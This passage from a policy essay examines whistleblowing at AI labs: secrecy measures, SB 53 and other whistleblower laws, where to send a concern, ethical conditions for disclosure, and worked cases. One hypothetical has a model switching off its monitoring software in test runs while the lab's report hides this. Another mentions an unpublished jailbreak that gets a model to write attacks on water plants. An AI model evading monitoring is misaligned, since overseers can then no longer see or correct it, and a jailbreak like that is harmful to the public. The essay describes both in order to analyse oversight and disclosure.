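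These costs are hard to blame on whistleblowers. OpenAI adopted tenting because it feared corporate espionage, particularly from China, and the labs have good reason to fear spies. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that former employees were not surprised, because staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also wanted tighter security. A lab would need most of these precautions even if no employee ever talked to a reporter, though it can also use them against employees who do.

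Hiring for loyalty would be more worrying, because it would leave fewer dissenters inside. If a lab rejects applicants who have criticised AI companies, its staff will be more likely to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right. Aschenbrenner's account of a lawyer asking about his team's loyalty suggests that OpenAI cared about it, but one account is not enough to show that the company hired for it. Loyalty may not even prevent disclosures. Bigus and Momsen cite an argument that strong loyalty to a company can lead employees to report wrongdoing there.

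The drawback that matters most for safety may be that staff write less honestly in internal documents. Stubben and Welch mention that managers may see a hotline as a liability, since opponents in a lawsuit can demand its records. A safety researcher's blunt memo creates the same risk. If a manager asks her to raise problems by phone instead, there is less to leak, but a colleague who joins the project a year later will not know that anyone saw the problem, and an outside evaluator will not find a record of it.

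Nobody has measured how much less candid people at AI labs have become. In Stubben and Welch's data, companies that used their hotlines more were not reported to regulators more often, so inviting staff to write down their complaints does not seem to lead them to take more of those complaints outside the company.

These measures have not stopped the leaks. More than two dozen people still talked to Mills in November 2026. The measures may have deterred others, but nobody knows how many more people would have talked if they had felt safer.

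### What is known at AI labs

Labs have changed their conduct after exposure, as OpenAI did with its exit agreements and its reporting policy. But these changes corrected existing practices, and evidence of deterrence would be a lab avoiding a bad practice because it had seen another lab get caught.

Anthropic is the closest example of deterrence, since it began removing its non-disparagement clauses the month after the *Vox* story about OpenAI, the industry's first major exposure. The timing suggests that its managers learned from OpenAI's embarrassment, though by then they also had to worry about questions over their own contracts. Google seems to have learned less, since it still had a similar agreement more than two years later.

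It is harder to tell whether labs now report incidents faster. The public learned of the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters four months after it ended. We cannot say whether four months is an improvement without knowing how long labs took to report such incidents before insiders began to speak out, or how many incidents remain secret.

No study has tested whether fear of exposure has prevented misconduct at an AI lab. Berger and Lee needed 1,800 companies, some of which had faced a similar law earlier, but only a handful of labs build the most capable models, and most of them are in California under the same laws. Nobody has a score that estimates from published documents how likely a lab is to be cutting corners. The best available evidence might be an internal message in which a manager cancels a shortcut because the press could find out, but such a message would probably become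 public only through a lawsuit or a leak.

One case suggests that fear of disclosure has limits as a deterrent. OpenAI had already faced several embarrassing disclosures when two employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, and the executives still prioritized speed.

### Why fraud is easier to deter

Many of the risks at AI labs are not covered by a written rule, whereas an accountant who hides a loss is breaking one and usually knows it. Bullock and Arnold compare this with Napster, a music-sharing service whose legality was unclear when it started in 1999. By the time judges ruled on it, services with slightly different technology had appeared, and the courts did not settle their legal position until 2005. If managers honestly believe that a risky launch is permissible, they will not expect to be punished for it. Other failures, such as the gap in Anthropic's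 filters, involve no decision. Fear of exposure could have shortened that gap only by making somebody check the filters more often.

The penalties for fraud are also large, and investigators can usually work out the sum involved. Suppose a lab would earn an extra $200 million by launching a model a month early without a test it had promised to run. A maximum fine of $1 million would not deter it, even if exposure were certain. With a 22% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be above $900 million to deter it. Small fines also leave little money to reward whistleblowers, and evidence from healthcare suggests that rewards matter a great deal.

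Investors could provide some of the missing deterrence. A listed lab such as Anthropic would lose far more from a 20% fall in its share price, as in the fraud cases, than from most fines. But shareholders punish fraud because it means profits are lower than they thought. News that a lab has a dangerously powerful model does not obviously imply lower profits, and might even encourage some investors. A penalty imposed after a catastrophe comes too late, and the company might be unable to pay it.

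Labs' published safety frameworks supply some of the missing rules. An insider can compare the tests a lab promised with what it did, which makes a broken promise easier to expose than a vague danger. A lab that fears exposure can avoid it by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them.

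## What the law protects, and where a concern can go

Suppose a lab in California tests a new model and finds that it gives novices real help with making a biological weapon. The lab thinks its safeguards are good enough and leaves the result out of the safety report it publishes at launch. An engineer who ran the test believes someone should know. She could tell her manager, an internal hotline, the board, an outside evaluator, a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. They differ in how well they can check her claim and keep it confidential. The law would protect her if she told some of them, but the extent of that protection depends on whether the lab has broken a law.

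### When leaving out a result is illegal

Staff at most American labs rely mainly on *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (California Legislature, 2026), which covers every industry. Employers may not stop employees from reporting a breach of the law to a government agency, to someone with authority over them or to a colleague who can investigate, and may not retaliate if they do. Employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that there was a breach, so the engineer would keep her protection even if a second test later cleared the model.

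Before California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, a lab that hid a dangerous result from the public probably broke no specific law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company that trains a very large model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk and their results. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both conditions in January 2026, but other labs have probably met them since with newer models.

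A lab may redact these reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it generally has to describe the kind of information it removed and why. In the example, the lab could have withheld the model's answers, but it should not have left readers to assume there was no worrying result. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. So the engineer probably has a breach to report, as does any other employee who knows about it. The attorney general can sue the lab for up to $1 million per violation.

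### Danger that breaks no law

The answer changes if the model instead helps criminals plan cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage, as in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however much damage it does. The lab's silence about the result might then be legal, and the general statute would not protect an engineer who reported it.

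SB 53 closes part of the main gap in American law by protecting some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. But it covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide which. Contractors have no protection, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

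The threshold also excludes many serious concerns. The institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, harm to children from a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would have needed to report a breach of some other law to be protected.

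Other laws set a lower bar. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety. American federal employees have had similar protection for decades. Since the late 1990s, Britain, where many Google DeepMind staff work, has protected reports that someone's health or safety is in danger.

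Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply the same "substantial and specific" test to AI companies nationwide. It would also protect people who report security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a model, and no employment contract could waive its protections. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with back pay and damages, according to Grassley's office in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Senators from both parties have sponsored the bill since May 2025.

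The bill was still not law in August 2026. In June Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors as well. POGO (2026) reported in September that the Senate's 50 to 46 vote to bring its defence bill to the floor had fallen short. The Senate could still negotiate with the House from its committee's draft, but the negotiators would then have to add the amendment, which was meant for the Senate floor.

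Congress might also weaken the existing protection. A bipartisan House draft would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If Congress overrode SB 53, the engineer could lose the rule that made the omission illegal. But the Senate draft could also help her. It would make companies show that they take reasonable precautions against harm, according to Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). California's general statute protects reports of any breach of federal law. If that statute survived, it would protect many reports of danger once companies had a federal duty to take precautions, even if the federal law didn't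 mention whistleblowers.

### Managers, hotlines and boards

The engineer's manager can check her claim fastest, because he can open the test logs the same day and may know of a second test that she missed. Asking him also keeps the information inside the company. But he may have written the misleading report himself, and once she has asked him about it, she will be the obvious suspect if anyone reports it later. If she does ask, she should do so in writing, because in a retaliation case she would have to show that raising the concern contributed to her dismissal.

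Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report was a contributing factor in her dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also order the lab to keep her on while the case continues, which matters if her shares are still vesting. The state's own penalty for retaliation is much weaker, at no more than $10,000.

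An internal hotline should reach someone other than the employee's manager. SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for safety staff, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share reports and responses with directors and officers every quarter. A director or officer accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law overall but credits it with recognising the need for secure channels and for notices that tell employees their rights.

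SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only four people ran the test that prompted a report, management will have few people to suspect. The Institute for Law & AI also found that staff may use the anonymous reporting channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but are protected from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for the belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the lab punished her.

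A company's own policy could offer more. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and Anthropic followed about a year later. Transformer found that OpenAI's policy had few specific protections and sent reports through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. Koch, who runs AIWI, wants labs to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not promised to do this when Transformer wrote.

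Microsoft promises anonymous reporting without retaliation, xAI keeps its policy private, and neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing theirs. Outsiders can compare what some labs promise, but not how any of them treats the people who report. Employees would learn more if a lab published ten reports and their outcomes than if it made more promises.

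A board can overrule the manager, order staff to hand over the logs and hire outside lawyers without the information leaving the company. Directors probably count as people with authority over the engineer, so the general statute should cover a report to them. But they meet only occasionally, and a quarterly summary may reach them after the model has launched. They also depend on executives for most of what they know, and on staff and investors for their power. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, pressure from staff and investors helped bring him back within days.

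### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

An evaluator such as METR may be the outsider best able to understand the missing result. Its researchers could ask for the logs, repeat the test and keep the details secret under their contract with the lab. But neither California law protects an employee who tells an evaluator, unless the evaluator somehow counts as one of the listed recipients. SB 53 also doesn't protect evaluators who report a lab, and a lab that dislikes their questions may be able to end the arrangement.

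In September 2026 several labs promised, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to Koch, President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation would not help an employee in court. Two days after signing the accord, OpenAI dismissed METR's contact, for reasons the two sides dispute. That promise did not settle how freely staff may talk to an evaluator.

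Shortly before the accord, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to require independent audits, because voluntary commitments go "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Their letter mentioned whistleblower protection as a measure beyond the minimum they asked for. The two measures would work better together, because if auditors had a legal right to question staff, the engineer could answer honestly without first working out whether her contract allowed it.

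### Regulators in California, Washington and Brussels

The most obvious regulator for the engineer to contact is California's attorney general, who can sue over a misleading safety report and runs a hotline for whistleblowers. The public cannot obtain the engineer's report through a records request. The attorney general may share it with other parts of government, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety or national security. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that the law does not require this route to be anonymous or confidential.

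She also needs protection from a lawsuit over trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. In the first version of the example, she could give the attorney general the test results. In the cyberattack version, she might have no violation to report, so the immunity might not apply. She could still describe the danger without the technical details, but the official would find it harder to check.

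If the lab has investors, she could also go to the SEC. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede people from telling it about possible breaches of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. She could report anonymously through a lawyer. But she would have to argue that the missing result misled investors, which is easier if the company is publicly traded. SEC staff also know far more about misleading accounts than about biological weapons.

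The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of the most capable models, test the models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a lab with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The office's reporting tool lets people send encrypted reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously, whereas company investigators often cannot ask an anonymous reporter for a missing document.

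The EU's whistleblower directive, passed in 2019, now protects people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and they can go straight to an authority without reporting internally first. But each member state enforces it through its own law, so an engineer in San Francisco could not easily use it against her employer. California's statute protects reports of breaches of American law, and the trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to American officials. She could therefore have less protection if she sent the lab's test data to the EU regulator than if she sent it to American officials, even though the EU regulator has the most power over the lab.

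### Legislators and journalists

A legislator can question executives in public and change the law. But most have few staff who could evaluate a biological test, and an individual member usually cannot force a company to answer. When members of Congress asked OpenAI about incidents other than the Hugging Face attack, the company refused to tell them, according to Koch and his co-authors. Constantin reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to the company in October about its dismissed researchers and also asked it to keep a pause on a model in place until independent oversight existed. They were in the minority party, which could not issue subpoenas.

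Confidentiality is weaker in Congress than at a regulator. The American Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they reveal in congressional proceedings. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. A congressional aide also gave Peiter Zatko's complaint about Twitter to a newspaper. California protects employees who testify before a public body holding a hearing or inquiry, but a private letter to one member is less certain to be protected. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that members of Congress count as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

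A journalist can check the engineer's claim only by finding other sources or documents, and nobody can contain the information once it is published. California's statutes do not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The trade-secret immunity does not cover public disclosure, and Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill would not protect disclosures to the media either. A reporter can promise to keep the engineer's name secret but cannot stop the lab from searching its own records for the source.

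The EU directive protects a person who goes public in any of three situations. In the first, she has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and has seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. In the second, she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. In the third, she would risk retaliation by going to an authority, or an authority is unlikely to deal with the problem, for example because it is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence.

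The table shows which recipients each law covers. The federal bill has not become law, and SB 53's protection for reports of danger applies only to safety staff.

| Recipient | California, breach of a law | SB 53, catastrophic danger | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or hotline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board | Probably | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | Not usually | No |
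| Regulator | Yes | Attorney general or a federal authority | Yes | Yes |
| Legislator | At a hearing or inquiry | Unclear | Only under the conditions for going public | Yes |
| Journalist | No | No | Under conditions | No |

### Whether to go to a regulator first

A confidential recipient weakens the unilateralist's curse because a harmful disclosure then requires two people to be wrong. In the earlier example with 25 insiders, a regulator's independent check cut the chance of harm from 98.7% to 15.7%. A hotline investigator or an evaluator can provide the same check if they judge the evidence for themselves. An investigator or evaluator who belongs to the engineer's circle and shares her fears will provide a much weaker check.

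The check also weakens if she keeps trying new recipients until one agrees with her. If each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly acting on a harmful complaint, the chance that at least one does so is 40% with three recipients and 70% with all seven kinds in the example. The most credulous recipient then decides, just as the most optimistic insider does when everyone can act alone. She can reduce this risk by telling each new recipient which others have already looked at the evidence and what they concluded.

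Some people doubt that American regulators can provide a useful second opinion on AI, and their first objection is that regulators lack staff. The Institute for Law & AI wants both the attorney general and California's emergency office, which receives the labs' incident reports, to have access to specialists who can judge catastrophic risks. Without them, an official may believe whichever side explains itself better, and the lab can afford more people to make its case.

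The second objection is that these offices lack powers. In the institute's analysis, the emergency office has no clear power to make a lab change its conduct, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such dangers. The engineer's report in the biological example could lead to a lawsuit and a fine. In the cyberattack example, an official might agree with her whole report and still have no way to act on it.

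Officials may also be unwilling to act. The Office of Special Counsel refers only about one in a hundred disclosures from federal employees for investigation, and nobody in AIWI's survey of lab staff was confident that the government would act on a report. The White House chose a voluntary accord over rules with penalties. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that AI safety staff have made, which will provide some evidence from that state.

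These weaknesses affect how much the engineer can learn from a regulator's silence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that stronger action would do good. If the regulator examines every report carefully and is right 84.1% of the time, its decision not to act should lower her estimate to 16%. If it examines only one report in five and ignores the rest, its silence should lower her estimate only to 46%. As with frightened colleagues, she needs to know why nobody has acted. She should ask for a reason, because she can learn far more from a reply that explains why the test was misleading than from months without an answer.

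*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), which comments on a draft of California's policy report, recommends a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, with set procedures for handling and acting on them. This would give labs less reason to fear that officials would leak their secrets, and staff more reason to expect a response. It also advises against protecting only reports that a company has broken its own policies, because companies would then have a reason to adopt weaker ones. SB 53 avoids this problem for safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but other employees still depend largely on what their lab has promised.

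Going to a regulator first is still the better choice for most concerns like the engineer's. She can go public later, but she cannot withdraw a story, and if an official ignores her, the only harm is the delay. The argument is weaker when the lab is about to release the model, or when no official has the power to stop it. The EU directive allows for both problems with its time limit and its exceptions for urgent danger and ineffective authorities. American law has no equivalent for AI staff. If the engineer reports to the attorney general and hears nothing for a year, California's whistleblower laws give her no added protection for talking to a journalist.

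## Telling a justified disclosure from a costly mistake

Whether a disclosure is legal does not determine whether it is justified or a mistake, so an insider has to judge it by something other than the law. Snowden had no legal right to release the court order that Verizon had received, yet a court later found that Congress had never authorised the programme the order revealed. Philosophers have proposed conditions for a justified disclosure since about 1980. Most of these conditions are older than Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse, but some guard against the curse anyway.

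### Loyalty, harm and complicity

The philosopher Sissela Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation. She says whistleblowing combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation, each with its own obligations. As dissenters, whistleblowers claim that the public interest is at stake, so they have to get the facts right and judge how serious and imminent the danger is. Because they are also being disloyal to colleagues, they should try internal routes first, unless there is no time or the people in charge are the culprits. And since an accusation can ruin an innocent person, they owe the accused fairness and should examine their own motives.

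The mix of dissent and accusation varies a great deal at AI labs. Coxon's resignation was mostly dissent. An engineer who says a named manager suppressed a test is mainly accusing him, and she needs much better evidence.

Richard De George, a business ethicist, asked when an engineer may go public about a dangerous product and when he must. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end crashes. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes part of his answer, which has five conditions:

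1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has told a superior about it.
3. If the superior does nothing, the employee has tried the other internal channels, including the board.
4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

The first three conditions make disclosure permissible, and all five together make it a duty. An engineer with no documents may therefore go public once the board has ignored her, though she does not have to. But an honest mistake is most likely in her case, so documentary evidence ought to be a condition of permission as well.

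In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis argued that this standard theory does not fit real whistleblowers. The paradox of burden is that the theory treats disclosure as the modest help any decent person owes a stranger, although whistleblowers often lose their careers. The paradox of missing harm is that the theory requires a threat of serious harm, while many whistleblowers expose wrongs, such as false records, that may injure nobody. The paradox of failure is that the theory requires evidence that disclosure will work, although it usually fails.

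Davis thought the point of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity. In his view, an employee has a duty to disclose if her organisation is doing something seriously wrong, her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows, and she is justified and correct in believing this. He tested the idea on Boisjoly's testimony to the Challenger commission, which came too late to save the crew but could still stop his company from using his silence to mislead the investigators. Defenders of the standard theory reply that a false record of the disaster would itself have been a serious harm. They add that De George's conditions are meant to be sufficient, so a disclosure that fails them may still be justified.

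Complicity also changes what an insider can learn from her colleagues. The unilateralist model assumes that a disclosure has the same value whoever makes it, but a reason based on complicity applies only to the person who is complicit. If a lab's misleading report relies on an engineer's tests, a colleague in marketing may know this but not share her reason to correct it. A weakness of Davis's account is that it leaves out the harm a disclosure might do. It also makes an insider's duty depend on whether she is right, which is what she is trying to find out.

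In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), the political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola contrast views that treat disclosure as an individual's last resort with views that treat it as an ordinary duty through which an organisation corrects itself. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, they argue that individual dissent can be praiseworthy without being a duty, but that reporting becomes a duty when it is part of how an organisation holds its members to account.

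A lab could, for example, require testers to enter every excluded test run in a register that the board reads. An engineer who listed hers would be doing her job. Nobody would have to decide whether a result was worth disclosing, so the most alarmed colleague could not make that decision for everyone. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues, against a related account, that disclosure should remain a last resort and that people's responsibility depends on their rank. The last-resort objection is persuasive for leaks to the press, but much less so for an internal register.

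### Whether leakers can judge the public interest

An official who leaks a state secret overrides a decision that voters have entrusted to their government. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls this "political vigilantism" and thinks it needs special justification in a democracy. To be justified on this view, the leak must expose serious wrongdoing or a policy the public ought to debate. The leaker should normally try lawful routes first, unless they would be useless, and must take serious precautions to limit the harm.

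Delmas claims that if leakers meet the last two conditions, the risk from deluded ones is "next to null". This is too optimistic, because leakers themselves decide whether the lawful routes are useless, and limiting the harm depends on foreseeing it. She is more convincing when she argues that colleagues' silence need not mean approval. She cites a television documentary according to which most NSA employees who knew about the domestic surveillance programme opposed it. If so, Snowden would have been wrong to infer from their silence that they approved.

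*The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) proposes a legal defence for people who leak classified documents. A leaker would have to show that she believed disclosure served the public interest, and that a reasonable person could have believed it too. She would also have to treat publication as a last resort and minimise the harm. Otherwise, the court might only reduce her sentence rather than acquit her. Boot accepts that this would protect some people whose leaks turn out to be mistakes. He thinks punishing them would be worse, because others would then keep quiet about real abuses.

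That rule is sensible for a judge but a poor guide for an insider. All 25 people in the earlier examples are reasonable, including the one who wrongly discloses. She has made an ordinary error of judgement and would probably pass Boot's test.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar is more doubtful that leakers can judge the public interest. Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* sets out three of his arguments: nobody elected or appointed the leaker to make the decision, leaks damage the trust that a government needs to function, and the leaker rarely knows why officials chose secrecy or what the disclosure will lead to. Kumar and Santoro answer that the third argument is "too demanding", since every choice under uncertainty has unforeseen consequences.

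Sagar's argument about elections is much weaker at an AI lab, because nobody elected its executives either. An employee who breaks a nondisclosure agreement breaks a promise, but usually doesn't override a democratic decision. Sagar's argument about knowledge applies almost unchanged. A tester may be certain that a report omits her result but not know whether the lab has since fixed the model.

Sagar still accepts that some leaks are justified. According to Aftergood's (2014) review of Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks*, a leaker needs clear evidence of an abuse of authority. The leak must not threaten public safety disproportionately and should be as limited as possible. Leakers should also give their names, except when the leak reveals gross wrongdoing.

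Two reviewers applied these conditions to Snowden and disagreed. Aftergood found that Snowden appeared to meet most or all of them, while Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, found that he failed most of them. They largely agreed on the facts, but Shafer did not count the surveillance as an abuse, because the president, a court and the responsible members of Congress had approved it. He also thought that Snowden's flight to Russia undid the good he had done by identifying himself, while Aftergood treated the flight as a separate and more troubling matter. Shafer concluded that the conditions were too strict, since he thought the leaks had done far more good than harm.

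### Conditions that guard against the curse

Good motives and sincerity do not guard against the unilateralist's curse, which arises even in a group where everyone means well. Kumar and Santoro propose to test a whistleblower's intent by asking whether she expects to lose more than she gains, though they acknowledge that the test is not enough on its own. Lemoine might well have passed it, and he was mistaken. Better protection would also make the test harder to pass, because a whistleblower who expected a reward and no retaliation would fail it, however accurate her report.

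Having to give a name deters some careless accusations, but also accurate ones. Suppose a rule against anonymity cut the share of insiders willing to disclose when they favour it from one in ten to one in fifty. In the example with 25 insiders, the rule would prevent about 25 harmful disclosures in every hundred and about 54 good ones.

Documented evidence is more useful if someone else judges it. De George's impartial observer is imaginary, and an engineer who is overconfident about her documents will also be overconfident about what the observer would think, so she should ask a real person. If each of the 25 must first convince one independent person whose judgement is as good as her own, the chance of a harmful disclosure falls from 98.7% to 47%. If each must convince two, it falls to 9.5%, and good disclosures still come out almost every time.

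A second opinion also works better than a stricter personal threshold when insiders are afraid to act. If only 2% of those who favour disclosure dare to act, a harmful disclosure happens 7.6% of the time and a good one 34.6%. Requiring each insider to convince two people first changes these figures to 0.2% and 25.9%, while the stricter threshold considered earlier changes them to 1.1% and 22.2%. The calculation assumes that an insider can find two independent people and consult them safely. A lawyer is often the safest choice but may not understand the test.

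Reporting internally first can provide the same check. Boot calls it a first test of whether the information is authentic, whether it shows wrongdoing, and whether disclosure would be worth the harm. It protects an employee from error only if she is willing to change her mind when an honest investigator rejects her claim. If she treats the hotline as a formality before calling a journalist, she gains nothing from it except perhaps a better legal position.

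Limiting a disclosure to what is necessary reduces the harm if the disclosure is a mistake, though it doesn't make a mistake less likely. It is also the one condition that an insider can largely control.

### Five questions

The premises of the model suggest what to ask about colleagues, and the better conditions suggest what to ask about the disclosure itself.

| Question | Favours disclosure | Favours waiting or asking someone else |
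|---|---|---|
| Do others hold these facts? | Few do, or only she has seen how they fit together | Many do, and some know more than she does |
| Why are they silent? | They are afraid, took part in it, or expect someone else to speak | They could speak safely and have thought about it |
| Can the recipient check the claim? | The recipient can examine the evidence and has no stake in it | The recipient has to take her word for it |
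| Can anyone undo the disclosure? | The recipient can close the file | Copies will spread |
| Is it the least that would serve? | Removing anything more would make the claim useless | It includes names, methods or files that the claim does not need |

A good answer about the recipient can make up for a bad one about colleagues, because a careful regulator stops most mistaken complaints however many people could have sent them. But no good answer makes up for releasing a dangerous method to everyone, so the answers can't simply be added into a score. They may also favour one route of disclosure and rule out another.

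### A suppressed test result

Ruth tests models at a lab in California. In 9 of 60 runs, a new model switched off the software that was monitoring it. The lab's published safety report states that testers saw no attempt to evade monitoring.

Six people have the results, including Ruth. Two wrote the report, one approved it, and the other two are testers like her. She asks the testers why they have said nothing. Both assumed that the authors had thrown out the runs because of a faulty setting. Ruth checks and finds that the fault affected 20 runs, including 4 of the 9 in which the model evaded monitoring. It still did so in 5 of the 40 sound runs, or 12.5%. The testers had an innocent reason for staying silent, and they were partly right. Ruth's claim is now smaller but better supported. She can infer very little from the silence of the three people responsible for the report.

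She writes to the authors, who reply that the report covers only "standard" runs, a limit the report doesn't mention. The anonymous hotline acknowledges her complaint but does nothing for two months. She then considers going to the state attorney general. His staff may know little about AI, but they can compare one sentence in a report with a table of results. The lab can give its side before anything becomes public, and the staff can drop the matter if she is wrong.

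The smallest disclosure that would work is the sentence, the results and the lab's reply. She can leave out the prompts that led the model to evade monitoring. She should include the faulty runs, even though they weaken her case, because officials who first hear about them from the lab will doubt everything else she sent.

The questions support a confidential report. De George would want her to go to the board first. If the board also did nothing and the danger to the public was serious enough, he would permit an outside report but wouldn't require one, since she has no strong evidence that it will prevent harm. Davis would come closer to calling an outside report a duty, because the lab used her tests to support a false statement. Talking to a newspaper would be harder to justify while the attorney general is still investigating.

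### A reckless strategy

Owen helps train models at another lab. He thinks its plan to let AI systems do most of its research will end with people losing control of them. He wants to resign, publish an essay and attach an internal slide with the target date for each stage.

Thousands of employees know about the strategy, and the lab has described it in public. Owen's colleagues argue about it openly at company meetings, and most of them disagree with him. They own shares and chose to work there, so he should give their opinion less weight, but he can't attribute it to fear of speaking up. He can get better evidence by putting his argument to outside researchers who own no stock in the lab and don't already share his worries.

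Nobody can check his forecast, but readers of the essay can check his reasoning, and the lab can reply the same day. He can make the same argument in the essay without the slide. Publishing the slide would show rivals the dates, and they might speed up to match them. The slide also has only a tiny chance of preventing the catastrophe he fears, so the break-even rule counts against publishing it.

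Owen's answers to these questions therefore permit the essay but count against the leak. He could object that the public ought to debate such a plan, and Delmas thinks the need for public debate can justify disclosing a policy even if it involves no wrongdoing. But the public can already debate this plan, because the lab has announced the strategy. If the slide showed that the lab had lied to a regulator about keeping people in charge of the research, Owen would have evidence like Ruth's, and he could take that part of the slide to the regulator.

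### A method that proves the danger

Farid tests safeguards at an AI lab and has found a way to phrase requests that gets the lab's model to write working attacks on the control systems of water plants. He reported it seven weeks ago, but the lab hasn't fixed it, and executives keep telling customers that the safeguards are robust. He wants to post the method online because he thinks nobody will believe him without it.

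About forty colleagues know the method. They discuss it freely inside the lab, and nearly all of them think publishing it would help attackers. Other people's judgement should weigh most in a situation like this, because they have the same facts, have considered the same step and have little reason to hide their opinion. Their silence about what the executives tell customers is weaker evidence, since they could lose their jobs for contradicting an executive.

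Posting the method would let anyone check his claim by trying it, which would be the best possible evidence by De George's standard. But he shouldn't post it, because letting anyone try the method would also do the most harm. A government testing body could run the same check in an afternoon and keep the method secret. Nobody could undo the post, because even if the lab repaired its own model, the method might still work on models that people have already downloaded.

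Publishing the method would also disclose more than Farid needs to. His complaint is that the safeguards fail and the lab knows it, and testers could confirm this by reporting how often his method succeeded. If he fears that someone will later accuse him of inventing it, he can publish a digital fingerprint of his notes, a short code calculated from the file. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but it lets people verify later that the file hasn't changed. Seven weeks is also well within the 90 days that software researchers often allow for a repair. Once the 90 days have passed, he could warn customers that the safeguards are weak without publishing the method.

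### Where the questions give no answer

Farid's case becomes much harder if criminals are already using the method, the lab denies it, and no official will answer before the weekend. Plant operators might need some technical detail to defend themselves, but the same detail would help more criminals. Sending it only to the operators might work, but with thousands of recipients it would probably leak. The questions help him identify what to weigh, but not which harm is larger.

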